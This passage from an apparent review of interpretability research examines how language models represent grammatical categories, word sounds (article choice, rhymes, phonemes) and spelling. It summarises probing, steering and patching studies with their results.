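| walk | (7, 4) | (9, 6) | (8, 5) |
| play | (3, 4) | (1, 6) | (2, 5) |
| Average | (5, 4) | (5, 6) | (5, 5) |

The word effect of "walk" is (8, 5) − (5, 5) = (3, 0), and the class effect of verbs is (5, 6) − (5, 5) = (0, 1). Adding both to the overall average, (5, 5), predicts (8, 6) for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is (9, 6), so the interaction is (1, 0). The squared lengths of the three effects are 9, 1 and 1, so the word effect accounts for 82% of the total and the other two for 9% each.

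In real data, chance differences between sentences would inflate the interaction, so Houghton and colleagues split each word's occurrences into two halves, estimated the effects in each half, and used the dot product of the two estimates in place of the squared length. Chance differences are independent between the halves, so they cancel on average.

The team first trained small networks on artificial languages in which they controlled the size of each effect. When a language had no interaction, networks with a nonlinear step still learned a detectable one in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This interaction was tiny, with a median share of 0.6% in the widest networks. Purely linear networks can't produce one. So a network can develop word-specific information even when the language doesn't require it.

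They then studied six language models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. At the deepest layer, the shares were:

| Effect | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |

These figures are shares of the variation that the three effects explain together. Most of the variation between individual hidden states (56–72%) came from the particular sentence, and the class effect accounted for only 1–3%. The interaction was almost absent at the embedding layer, where a word has the same vector in both classes, and it grew with depth.

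The word and class effects were nearly at right angles, so the class direction carries very little information about which word is present. The interaction overlapped with both effects more than expected by chance. To test whether the interaction also carried class information, the researchers removed the shared class direction and trained a separate probe for each word. In Pythia 1.4B, these probes distinguished nouns from verbs with 94% accuracy and subjects from objects with 84%, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50%.

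Each probe was tested on the word it was trained on, so these high scores don't show that the remaining information is abstract. The interaction averages to zero across words by definition, which leaves no common direction for a probe to apply to a new word.

### Measuring the proportion

A grammatical category can thus be partly abstract and partly item-specific, and the decomposition makes it possible to measure the proportion. Two effects distinguish a word's uses as a noun and as a verb: the class effect, which is the same for all words, and the interaction, which isn't. If B and G are their shares,

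shared proportion = B / (B + G)

This is 1 if all words shift in the same direction from noun to verb, and 0 if they have no direction in common. With many words, it roughly equals the average cosine between the noun-to-verb directions for pairs of words, so it is closely related to the parallelism score.

The shares reported in *Everyone Was Right* give a shared proportion of about 0.25 to 0.43 for nouns and verbs, and 0.37 to 0.52 for subjects and objects. In all six models, the subject-object distinction is more abstract than the noun-verb distinction.

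A probe also needs varied training words, because a direction learned from one word includes that word's interaction. At a shared proportion of 0.25, the cosine between that direction and the direction for a new word is only about 0.25. Averaging over many words cancels the interactions and leaves the class effect, which raises the expected cosine to √0.25 = 0.5.

The same calculation works for other properties, with languages, prompt formats or wordings in place of words. It requires examples of every combination of class and condition, such as harmful and harmless requests in each wording. A test on new conditions needs fewer combinations, but its result also depends on how well separated the classes are.

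## Do models trained only on text represent how words sound?

Language models trained only on text learn a lot about how words sound. Text contains evidence of pronunciation, such as rhyming poems, dictionary entries, and the use of "an" before "hour". Linear probes can recover sounds and rhymes from a model's hidden states, and steering those states can change which article or rhyme the model writes. But this knowledge is uneven. For example, a direction in the hidden states that controls the choice between "a" and "an" has little effect on the model's answers to direct questions about sound.

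### "A" or "an"

English speakers choose between "a" and "an" by the first sound of the next word, not its first letter, so they say "a university" but "an hour". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses this rule to test whether models rely on one representation shared across words or memorise the article for each word.

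The researchers studied three small models. They collected tokens that directly follow "a" or "an" in English Wikipedia, keeping those that did so at least 30 times and followed the same article at least 95% of the time. They labeled tokens that usually followed "an" as starting with a vowel sound, and those that usually followed "a" as starting with a consonant sound. They then trained a linear probe on the embeddings of tokens whose first letter matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour", "honor", "one" and "university". A probe that relied on the first letter would get all of these exceptions wrong.

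| Model | Training tokens | Exceptions classified correctly | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8,934 | 41 of 41 | none |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8,915 | 39 of 41 | "heir", "honors" |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9,873 | 49 of 50 | "hei" |

The probe therefore didn't rely on the first letter. But English has few such exceptions, and some are closely related, such as "honor" and "honors", so they aren't all independent tests.

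Kim and Lee then removed the probe's direction from all the embeddings and trained a new probe on what was left. It did no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. A small nonlinear network had classified 98–100% of the exceptions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 49–54% after the removal (with both classes weighted equally). The information therefore lies along a single direction, d, unlike the gender information in word embeddings described earlier, which was spread over many directions.

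To test whether the models use d, Kim and Lee invented tokens. They drew 500 random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real embeddings, removed each vector's component along d, and added a chosen amount back:

z(α) = z̃ + αd

Here z̃ is the random vector with its component along d removed, and α is the new component along d. The models had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", with the invented token in place of the noun. They used "a" before almost all the invented tokens when α was set to the average for consonant-initial words, and "an" before most of them when it was set to the average for vowel-initial words. The tendency to use "an" was weaker, which fits with "a" being much more common in English. The versions of a token differ only in α, and none of them occurred in training, so memorised entries can't explain the switch.

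### Choosing the article before the noun

In ordinary writing, unlike in the translation test, the model has to choose the article before it can read the noun. Kim and Lee therefore looked for information about the coming noun in the hidden state just before the article. For each layer, they trained a linear map from this state to the final hidden state one position later, from which the model predicts the next word. In the late layers, the word after the article was among the map's top five candidates about 90% of the time, far more often than in the same test at random positions.

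They then used the map in reverse. If a direction d matters one position later, the corresponding direction before the article is Wᵀd. They took 1,000 cases where the model was about to write "a" and 1,000 where it was about to write "an", and set the component along Wᵀd to the average of the opposite group. At the best layers, this flipped 84–90% of the choices. The same procedure flipped 86% in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model.

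These tests used only passages in which the model's top predictions for both the article and the next word were correct, so they don't show how often models anticipate a noun. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested this in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a".

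Hanna and Ameisen also found features for the planned noun, such as "accountant", that were active before the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely. Changing them had much less effect when the researchers kept them from influencing other features, so the noun features seem to affect the article largely through separate features that promote a particular article. This supports Kim and Lee's account, in which the model anticipates a word and then uses a property of that word to choose the article.

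### Four other languages

Kim and Lee repeated the test with invented tokens in four languages, using a different model for each.

| Language | Forms | What decides between them |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 을 or 를, which mark an object | whether the noun ends in a consonant |
| Turkish | "-de/-te" or "-da/-ta", meaning "in" or "at" | whether the preceding vowel is a front or back vowel |
| Italian | "un" or "uno", meaning "a" | the sounds at the start of the noun |
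| French | "le/la" or "l'", meaning "the" | whether the noun begins with a vowel sound |

In all four languages, changing the token's component along the learned direction shifted the model's choice towards the matching form. In French and Italian, where the article comes before the noun, steering the representation of the anticipated noun flipped 75% and 66% of the choices, respectively.

The Korean and Turkish results show that the method works beyond English, but they are weaker evidence that models represent sound. Spelling in both languages shows the relevant sound directly, so a direction that tracks only letters would give the same result. Only the English experiment tested cases where spelling and sound conflict.

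### Sound, or only "takes an"?

Kim and Lee also asked the English models directly whether an invented noun begins with a vowel or consonant sound. Changing α affected these answers only weakly and inconsistently.

Their explanation is that the two abilities depend on different evidence in the training text. To choose articles, a model only needs to learn which article comes before each word. To answer questions about sound, it needs texts that describe pronunciation, and no text describes how an invented token is pronounced. Kim and Lee asked only about invented tokens, so a model that failed their test might still answer correctly about a real word such as "hour".

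The failure also raises the question of what d represents. Kim and Lee call it phonological, but they took their labels from article use and acknowledge that the labels may be imperfect proxies for sound. Their conflict split separates sound from spelling, but it can't separate "begins with a vowel sound" from "takes 'an'", because the two agree for nearly every English word.

The way a model predicts words makes the narrower reading plausible. Apart from a rescaling step, a token's score as the next word is the dot product of its output vector u and the final hidden state h:

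score = u · h

After "an", the model has to raise the scores of thousands of words and lower many others. It can do this by adding a single vector to h if the output vectors of words that take "an" have a larger component along it than those of words that take "a". The three small models use the same vectors as embeddings and as output vectors, so learning which words follow each article could produce a direction like d even in a model that represented nothing else about sound.

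The French word "héros" (hero) could help separate the two readings. It begins with a vowel sound because its "h" is silent, but it takes "le" instead of "l'". A direction for sound would group it with "homme" (man), which takes "l'", while a direction for article use would group it with "livre" (book). Kim and Lee's French labels follow the article, so their experiment doesn't address this. On either reading d is abstract, since thousands of words share it and it works for tokens the model has never seen. But a direction for "takes 'an'" would be of little use for learning how a word is pronounced.

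### Phonemes in Llama 3.2

McLaughlin and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their labels from a pronunciation dictionary. Their probe has a direction for each of 44 English phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. As described earlier, the probe was right for about 96% of words, and the researchers could use its vowel directions to change the model's rhymes. The probe predicts which phonemes a word contains but not their order, so "tab" and "bat" have the same label. The researchers also didn't separate sound from spelling, so some of the probe's accuracy may come from information about letters.

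McLaughlin and colleagues then used activation patching to find which parts of the model use information about how words sound. They prompted the model for a word that rhymes with, for example, "clean" in one run and "track" in another, and moved the output of one component at a time between the two runs. One attention head in layer 12 accounted for 0.48 of the difference between answers such as "keen" and "back", and the next-highest value was 0.19. At the end of the prompt, this head attends to the word that needs a rhyme and seems to copy information about its sound, so they call it a phoneme mover head.

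Many of the tokens that the head's output promotes sound similar to the target word, and some of these are in other scripts. For "plush", one was an Arabic token pronounced "sh", and for "clean", one was a Hindi token pronounced "een". These tokens share no letters with the English words, so the head's output carries information beyond English spelling. The model may have learned which tokens sound alike across scripts from names and other words that appear in several scripts.

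In 100 runs, the researchers checked by hand whether at least five of the ten tokens the head promoted most contained sounds similar to those in the target rhyme. They compared this with whether the model's ten most likely next tokens included a correct rhyme.

| Tokens promoted by the head | Model finds a rhyme | Model finds no rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Similar in sound | 55% | 25% |
| Not similar | 0% | 18% |

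The published figures add up to 98%. The model found a rhyme only when this head's output was suitable, and it often failed even then.

Disabling this head together with two others that attend to the same places stopped the model from producing rhymes as single tokens. Given "plush", it might write "l" and then "ush", and the results only sometimes rhymed. The model seems to fall back on spelling, changing the start of the word and copying the written ending.

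Phoneticians classify vowels by how far forward the tongue is and how open the mouth is. McLaughlin and colleagues plotted the vowel directions along the two axes on which the head's outputs varied most. Front, central and back vowels appeared in that order, and each group was ordered by openness. Pairs of consonants such as "b" and "p", which differ only in whether the vocal cords vibrate, were separated in a consistent direction along another axis.

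Several vowels, including the one in "bit", were out of place compared with the human vowel chart. The researchers suggest this is because these vowels often form part of a diphthong, a combination of two vowel sounds in one syllable. They judged the arrangement from plots and didn't calculate how closely it matches the chart, so the evidence for this detailed map is weaker than the evidence that individual phoneme directions affect rhymes.

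### Planning a rhyme

To write a rhyming couplet, a model must carry information about the first line's ending to the end of the second. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, does this. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed them, the model switched much more often to other rhymes such as "habit", and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. The researchers could also make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme.

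So Claude had a candidate rhyme before it began the second line. This shows planning but reveals little about how the model represents sound, because a "rabbit" feature stands for a whole word. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) also point out in *What's the plan?* that the evidence comes from a few examples in one closed model, so outsiders can't check it.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with a simpler method. They used ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ing" and "-ight". They subtracted the average hidden state for one group from the average for another, then scaled the difference and added it to the hidden state at a single token at the end of the first line. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced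 the new rhyme about as often as they produced a correct rhyme without steering.

In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers traced much of this effect to two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line. Replacing only these heads' outputs reproduced 59–93% of the steering effect in four couplets. The same heads contributed little when the model answered questions.

Words that rhyme often share a written ending, so these steering vectors might represent the letters "-ight" rather than a sound. Hanna and Ameisen's features are better evidence for sound. The researchers found separate features in Qwen3 for a rhyme's vowel and its final consonant, and such features can respond to several spellings of the same sound. In one couplet, these features helped the model rhyme "stayed" with "laid". The model can combine the same features in different rhymes, so this representation is more abstract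 than a separate entry for each ending. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features with those from another couplet, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for normal rhymes in the largest model.

In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), linear probes predicted the second rhyming word much better from the last word of the first line and from the line break than from positions within the second line. Information about that word appeared at the line break only in larger models.

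Two studies disagree about whether open models shape the rest of a line to suit its rhyme. Maar and colleagues found that the second line tended to lead to the intended rhyme even without the first line. Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that steering a model towards a new rhyme produced a line that suited it better. But both studies found that changing the hidden state at the end of the first line changes the rhyme at the end of the second.

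### What splitting words into letters changes

A model that receives a word as one token has to learn the word's sound without access to its letters. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi tested whether separating the letters helps. Their probe classified 200 rhyming and 200 non-rhyming pairs of words. The rhyming words had different final letters, such as "night" and "kite". Liao and Shi presented the words normally or with slashes between the letters, as in "b/o/y", which makes the tokenizer treat each letter separately.

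For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's accuracy was:

| Depth in the model | Normal words | Words split into letters | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (embeddings) | 72.5% | 56.3% | 48.8% |
| 20% | 79.8% | 85.1% | 48.7% |
| 40% | 79.0% | 84.0% | 51.7% |
| 60% | 77.9% | 80.0% | 49.3% |
| 100% | 74.9% | 79.5% | 50.8% |

Splitting also helped the other models at almost every depth. In GPT-neo, an older model, accuracy at 40% depth rose from 72.4% to 83.9%. ByT5, which reads text in units no larger than a character, reached about 80% without slashes.

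The first row suggests that random vectors are too weak a baseline. Liao and Shi use the hidden state of the prompt's last token, and at 0% depth this is only that token's embedding. No attention head has yet brought in information about the first word, so the probe can't compare the two words. It still reaches 72.5%, so the end of the second word apparently contains some information about the answer. Deeper layers add at most 7 points.

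When the words are split, the last token is a single letter and reveals much less. Accuracy then rises from 56.3% to 85.1% as the model processes the text, so the split words are better evidence that it works out whether two words rhyme. They also show that the model can get from letters to sounds, which is a different ability from storing the sound of a whole token.

Liao and Shi also trained probes to predict a word's phonemes and its number of syllables. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. The best layers of Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.39 for phonemes and 0.71 for syllables, while random vectors scored close to zero or below. The phoneme score is hard to interpret because the probe had to predict arbitrary code numbers. Two similar sounds can have distant numbers, so a model could represent pronunciation well and still score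 badly. Liao and Shi accepted this limitation because a more suitable probe would have been complex enough to learn pronunciation on its own.

Information that a probe can read doesn't always improve a model's answers. When Liao and Shi asked models directly whether words rhyme, adding slashes didn't reliably help. Kim and Lee found a similar gap between hidden states and answers when they asked models directly about sound, although their models had only invented tokens to work with.

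### Tokens that cut across syllables

Tokenizers split words according to how often pieces occur in text, so the pieces often don't match syllables. Liao and Shi measure the mismatch by checking every position between two letters:

misalignment = positions where only one of the two splits has a boundary / all positions

"Musical" has three syllables, "mu-si-cal", but a tokenizer might split it into "mus" and "ical". The syllable boundaries fall after the second and fourth letters, and the token boundary falls after the third. The two splits differ at three of the six positions between letters, so the misalignment is 3/6 = 0.5.

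One experiment compared probes on 1,000 words with no misalignment and 1,000 with a misalignment value above 0.25. In Llama 3.1 8B at 40% depth, the probe for the number of syllables had an R² of 0.94 on aligned words and 0.79 on misaligned ones. At 60% depth, the phoneme probe scored 0.39 on aligned words and 0.35 on misaligned ones. Probes on most of the other models also did better on aligned words.

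Token counting is a simpler explanation for the syllable result than better knowledge of sound. Every token in an aligned word is one syllable, so a probe can find the number of syllables by counting tokens. BERT and GPT-neo add each token's position to its embedding, which makes counting easy, and their R² on aligned words was already 0.999 and 0.945, respectively, at the embeddings. Token counting explains the phoneme result less well, but there the difference is small in Llama 3.1 8B and absent in BERT.

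Misaligned words also have more cognates in other languages, such as "musik" for "music". Liao and Shi conjecture that varied spellings lead tokenizers to choose awkward splits, but note that their evidence is mostly correlational.

As a remedy, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 general conversations and 1,200 exercises on rhymes, syllables and pronunciation. In the exercises and some of the conversations, the model learned to write words in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which has a symbol for each sound. It then did better on all three tasks, but its score fell from 69.9% to 68.8% on a mathematics test and from 65.3% to 64.4% on a general knowledge test.

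The test words didn't appear in the exercises, so the model must have learned their pronunciations earlier or worked them out from the spelling. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model writing down information that its hidden states already contained.

### Errors in naming pictures

A comparison with stroke patients appears to contradict these findings. People with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, sometimes replace a word with one that has a similar meaning ("dog" for "cat") and sometimes with one that sounds similar ("mat" for "cat"). *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compared 88 patients with LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes in images and text but no sound. The researchers damaged the model by adding random noise to its weights, then had it name 175 pictures.

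Six of the eight types of response, including correct answers and errors of meaning, tended to be common for the same pictures in patients and in the model, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The other two types were real words that sound like the right one (0.11) and made-up words that don't resemble it (0.08), and neither correlation was statistically significant.

Yang and colleagues explain this through phonological neighbours, words that differ by a single sound. Neighbours compete when a person prepares to speak, so a word's neighbours affect which pictures lead to errors like "mat". They conclude that models trained on text lack this structure, but they inferred the absence of phonology from the model's architecture and didn't probe its hidden states.

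These results can all be true. To name a picture, a speaker has to assemble the sounds of "cat", but LLaVA only has to write a token, so it could represent the similarity between "cat" and "mat" without using it for this task. Similarly, Gemma's rhyme heads contribute little when it answers questions. The comparison with patients is evidence about what LLaVA uses to name pictures, and it doesn't outweigh the direct evidence of sound information in Llama and Qwen.

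The correlations are also weak evidence that the two phonological categories differ from the rest. The 95% confidence interval for similar-sounding words (−0.04 to 0.26) overlaps the one for errors of meaning (0.17 to 0.46). Made-up words that resemble the right one also involve sound, but their correlation was 0.35, which Yang and colleagues attribute to how hard the pictures are in general. A more direct test would be to check whether the damaged model's wrong words sound like the right ones more often than their spelling would predict.

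### What models learn from speech

Models trained on recordings represent individual sounds much more clearly. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, studied such models in 96 languages and found directions for the features that distinguish speech sounds. Subtracting the vector for "t" from the vector for "d" gives a direction for voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords. Adding that direction to "p" gives "b", so the voicing direction carries over from one pair of consonants to another.

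The direction's scale is also meaningful, because adding more or less of it produces sounds with more or less voicing. Ordinary spelling doesn't show these degrees, since it has only "p" or "b". *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) builds on these directions and calculates each one by subtracting the average vector of sounds without a feature from the average vector of sounds with it.

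*Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) measured the arrangement of vowels, which McLaughlin and colleagues had judged from plots. Orhan and colleagues trained a linear probe to find a space in which the distances between vowels match differences in how people pronounce them. In wav2vec 2.0, a model trained on English speech, these distances and differences had a correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.2 in an untrained copy. Versions trained on French speech, music or environmental sounds generally did worse, so the arrangement depends on experience with the language, not just on processing sound. Orhan and colleagues didn't run this test on text models, so it doesn't show how closely Llama's vowel map resembles one learned from speech.

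## What do models know about letters, spelling and length?

Language models learn a lot about how their tokens are spelled, although they never receive the letters. A linear probe can read some of this information from the embeddings, while other parts appear only when the model has to spell a word or answer a question about it. Researchers have traced one surface property, the number of characters in a line of text, in much more detail. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this number as a position on a curve and uses the same curve for texts on any subject.

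### Early evidence that embeddings contain spelling

Because a model receives each token as an indivisible symbol, it can learn spelling only from the contexts where tokens appear. A token's spelling doesn't change with context, so researchers first looked for spelling information in the embeddings.

In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a small network to spell a token from its embedding alone. After training on 32,000 tokens, the network correctly spelled 32% of unseen tokens from RoBERTa-Large and 33% from GPT-2 Medium. With random vectors in place of the embeddings, it spelled none. Related words in the training set helped, since a network that has learned to spell "dog" may also be able to spell "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed similar tokens and forms of the same word from the training set, accuracy fell to about 17% for both models.

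They also tried teaching a model's embeddings to spell before the main training. By 1,000 training steps, this made almost no difference to how well the model predicted text. The model either picked up the spelling it needed very quickly or didn't need much.

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, used an easier task: they trained a nonlinear probe for each letter to predict whether a token contains it. For GPT-J they reported an F1 score of 93.7, compared with 48.4 for random embeddings. F1 is high only if a probe finds most of the tokens that contain the letter and raises few false alarms. But Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that GPT-J's score seems to be for the letter "z" alone. Rare letters were the easiest, and the vowels "a", "e", "o" and "u" scored between 83 and 86.

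### Which letters, and in which order

In a LessWrong post, MW and JB trained 26 linear probes for this task on GPT-J's embeddings and got F1 scores close to those of the nonlinear probes. They then trained probes for the first letter. Picking the probe direction closest to a token's embedding gave the right first letter for 98.7% of tokens, slightly better than GPT-J's own answers (96.7%). These scores cover the whole vocabulary, apparently including the tokens used for training, so accuracy on new tokens may be lower.

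By contrast, *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, June 2025) reported that a linear classifier couldn't extract the letters at the first five positions of a token from the embeddings of the models studied. A nonlinear probe predicted the first letter with over 80% accuracy in three of four models but did worse at each later position.

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between presence and position. "Bat" and "tab" contain the same letters, so a code that records only which letters are present can't tell them apart. A model might also give earlier letters more weight:

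| Word | Entry for "a" | Entry for "b" | Entry for "t" |
|---|---|---|---|
| bat | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| tab | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

In this toy code, a linear probe can check whether a word contains "b" by testing whether the entry for "b" is above zero, and the largest entry gives the first letter. The second letter is the one whose entry is exactly 0.5. A nonlinear probe can pick out that middle value, but a linear probe can't, because it can only test whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold.

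GPT-J's embeddings show some signs of such a code. When MW and JB removed the direction for a token's first letter, the closest remaining direction was often the one for its second letter, less often the one for its third, and so on.

The distinction between a letter's presence and its position doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because identifying a word's first letter also requires information about position. The best evidence comes from *Character Information in Language Models* by Acharya, Rimal and colleagues. In November 2026, they tested linear probes on 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using words the probes hadn't seen in training. They compared each probe with the best predictor that uses only a word's length and which letters it contains. In all 16 models, the probes for the first and last letters beat this baseline.

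So Hiraoka and Inui's statement, made in a footnote without figures, is probably too broad. But Acharya and colleagues included words made of several tokens. If "walking" ends in the token "ing" and the probe has seen that token in other words, the probe can give the last letter without any general code for letters. Hiraoka and Inui avoided this problem by using only single tokens. It is still unclear whether a linear probe can read the middle letters of a single token from its embedding.

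### Changing the first letter

MW and JB also tested whether GPT-J uses the first-letter directions. They changed a token's embedding x by subtracting a multiple of its component along the probe direction w:

x′ = x − k · (component of x along w)

Setting k = 1 removes the component, but GPT-J still named the right first letter for 94.5% of tokens. Setting k = 2 reverses the component, and GPT-J then named the wrong letter for 25% of tokens. On average, changing GPT-J's answer required moving an embedding about four times as far as changing the probes' prediction did. The model therefore seems to use these directions together with other information about the first letter.

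GPT-J's errors were systematic. When its answer first changed, it became the token's second letter in 42% of cases, the third in 24%, and a letter not in the token in only 14%. The model usually retained the word's meaning. With k = 2, it gave "a" as the first letter of "hatred" but still defined the word as a strong feeling of dislike or hostility.

Adding the direction for a different letter made GPT-J name that letter in 94% of 300 trials, and in 98% when the researchers gave all the directions equal length. This is good evidence that the probes didn't just memorise the directions. But the changes couldn't be much larger, because embeddings pushed far from the normal range lost their meaning.

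### Where in the layers the model spells a word

Hiraoka and Inui also probed the hidden states while models wrote words out letter by letter. To predict the third letter of "token", for example, they used the hidden state just after the model had read "token: t o". Early layers gave partial information about the next letter. Accuracy then dropped in most models, and later it rose sharply at what the researchers call the breakthrough layer, about 45% of the way through Llama 3 8B. The probes were almost perfect in the highest layers.

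In three of the four models, the breakthrough came at the layer that attends most to the word being spelled, which suggests that the model retrieves the next letter from that word. However, a model also prepares its output in the late layers, so a probe there may just detect the letter the model is about to write. The model could also use the letters already written. After "l i b e r", it could predict "t" with little information about the token "libert".

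Acharya and colleagues separated stored information from information that appears on request. They probed each word in a neutral sentence ("The word 'cat' appears in this sentence") and then probed the end of a prompt that asked for a property, such as the last letter. For some properties, much of what a linear probe found at the word was already in the embedding:

| Property | Share already in the embedding |
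|---|---|
| First letter | 53–56% |
| Last letter | 69–73% |
| Most frequent letter | 75–82% |

These are shares of the accuracy above the baseline, so they don't mean that embeddings contain most of a word's spelling.

The information at the end of the question increased with model size, but only in the later layers, while the information stored at the word itself didn't reliably increase. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the last letter was harder to read at the end of the question (26 points above the baseline) than at the word (31 points). In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it was easier to read at the end of the question (43 points, compared with 34 at the word). About 70% of the question's effect depended on asking for the last letter, and asking about another property of the word's spelling had almost no effect. The researchers don't know whether larger models compute something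 new at this point, combine information from several tokens, or only make existing information easier for a linear probe to read.

Models seemed to represent word length only when asked about it. Probes for length did no better than the baseline at the word itself, but beat it by 38 points at the end of the question. The embeddings may still contain information about length, because the baseline uses which letters a word contains, and that is nearly enough to tell how many there are.

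### How models learn spelling without seeing it

Sato and Sasano trained small models on altered texts to find out where character knowledge comes from. Like Kaushal and Mahowald, they used nonlinear probes to test whether a token contains a given letter, but they first corrected for token length. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe that detects only length can do better than chance. When they matched the length distributions of tokens with and without the letter, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.0% for GPT-J and from 79.4% to 75.5% for GPT-2.

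They then trained a GPT-style model on three versions of the same web text. In one version, they replaced each token with the same random string every time it appeared. This kept the grammar and the contexts but broke any link between spelling and meaning. In another, they replaced every letter at random each time it occurred, which left no regular spelling. They also compared whole-word tokens with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single letters and joins frequent pairs in a fixed order of priority.

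| Training text | Byte-pair encoding | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Random string for each token | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Random letters throughout | 58.2% | 50.0% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When tokens were whole words and spelling had no link to meaning or grammar, the model learned nothing about letters. With byte-pair encoding, it learned something about them even when the letters were random, so the tokenization itself must provide some information about spelling.

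The clues to a token's spelling come from the order in which the tokenizer joins letters. If joining "t" and "h" has high priority, the tokenizer will rarely split them, so a token that ends in "t" will rarely come before one that starts with "h". A model that learns which tokens follow each other therefore learns something about their letters. In a test with a specially built tokenizer, accuracy on random letters fell from 62.4% to 50.1% when the researchers swapped tokens at random, which removed these patterns.

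Spelling rules provide further clues. English words rarely begin with "ck", for example, and "tch" tends to follow a short vowel. Sato and Sasano cut words into blocks of three letters, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e", and the position of the cuts no longer depended on the word's letters. Accuracy was 80.3% for blocks inside words and 50.1% for those at the start. They attribute the difference to the first block having no earlier block to constrain it. The 50.1% is surprisingly low, though, because the model also uses the first block to predict the second.

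Meaning and grammar contribute less. "Slip", "slide" and "slope" share letters and an idea of sliding. When the probe couldn't rely on letter pairs from its training, whole-word accuracy fell from 61.2% to about 57.5%. Some of this drop may come from related forms such as "slide" and "slides" rather than a link between sound and meaning. Removing grammatical endings such as "-ed" and "-s" from the training text lowered accuracy to 58.2%. Kaushal and Mahowald had already noted that 85% of English adverbs contain a "y", compared with about 12% of all words.

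They had also suggested that models learn about spelling from the different ways a tokenizer can split one word. GPT-J's tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole after a space but otherwise splits it into "d" and "ictionary", and it splits the misspelling "dicionary" into "d", "icion" and "ary". A model that learns which letters make up each token can connect these versions. In simple word embeddings, splitting 5% of words at random raised the probe's F1 score from 63.2 to 66.0, but splitting half of them lowered it to 62.3.

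No single source was necessary in all these experiments. Models needed the link between spelling and meaning or grammar when tokens were whole words, and the tokenizer's joining rules when the letters were random. These models were small, and large models may also learn from dictionaries, word games and other texts that spell words out.

### How well current models handle letters

Late-2026 results depend heavily on whether the model has to answer immediately. The largest models that Acharya and colleagues tested could name a word's last letter almost perfectly without written reasoning. Counting how often a letter occurs was much harder. On a carefully balanced counting task, the best linear probe was right only about 66% of the time, and the models' own answers were 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate than the probes at every model size.

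Before the task was balanced, words with three occurrences of a letter tended to be long, and about half the questions about them concerned the letter "e". A probe could do well from these clues alone. Only 2 of 16 models beat a baseline that used them, compared with 14 in the balanced version.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that when some older small models, versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, answered counting questions directly, their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave the same number, usually 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the options.

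Newer models do better on related tasks. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters in October 2026. Some wrote out their reasoning before answering, some answered directly, and some did both in separate runs. After four worked examples, the results were:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| String length, presence of a letter, palindromes, longest of several strings | at least 90% in 25 of 32 tests of the larger models |
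| Number of edits needed to turn one string into another | 89% for GPT-OSS-20B, 0–43% for the others |
| Copying the text between two character positions in a document | at most 6.75% |

GPT-OSS-20B, which did best on edits, always reasoned in writing, but written reasoning didn't help consistently. In Qwen3.6 27B, it raised accuracy on palindromes from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt had no examples, but lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt had four. In Gemma 4 31B, it made almost no difference on the easier tasks.

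Models made more errors counting a word's characters when the word was split into more tokens. Without written reasoning, their accuracy fell from 97.7% on English words of one token to 46.2% on words of six or more. Larni and colleagues conclude that tokens hide the letters inside them, but the models did best on one-token words, whose letters would also be hidden. Words with more tokens are also longer, and the model has to add up the lengths of the pieces. For example, Gemma 4 31B's tokenizer splits the 10-letter word "undeclared" into "unde", "cl" and "ared", and the model gave its length as 11.

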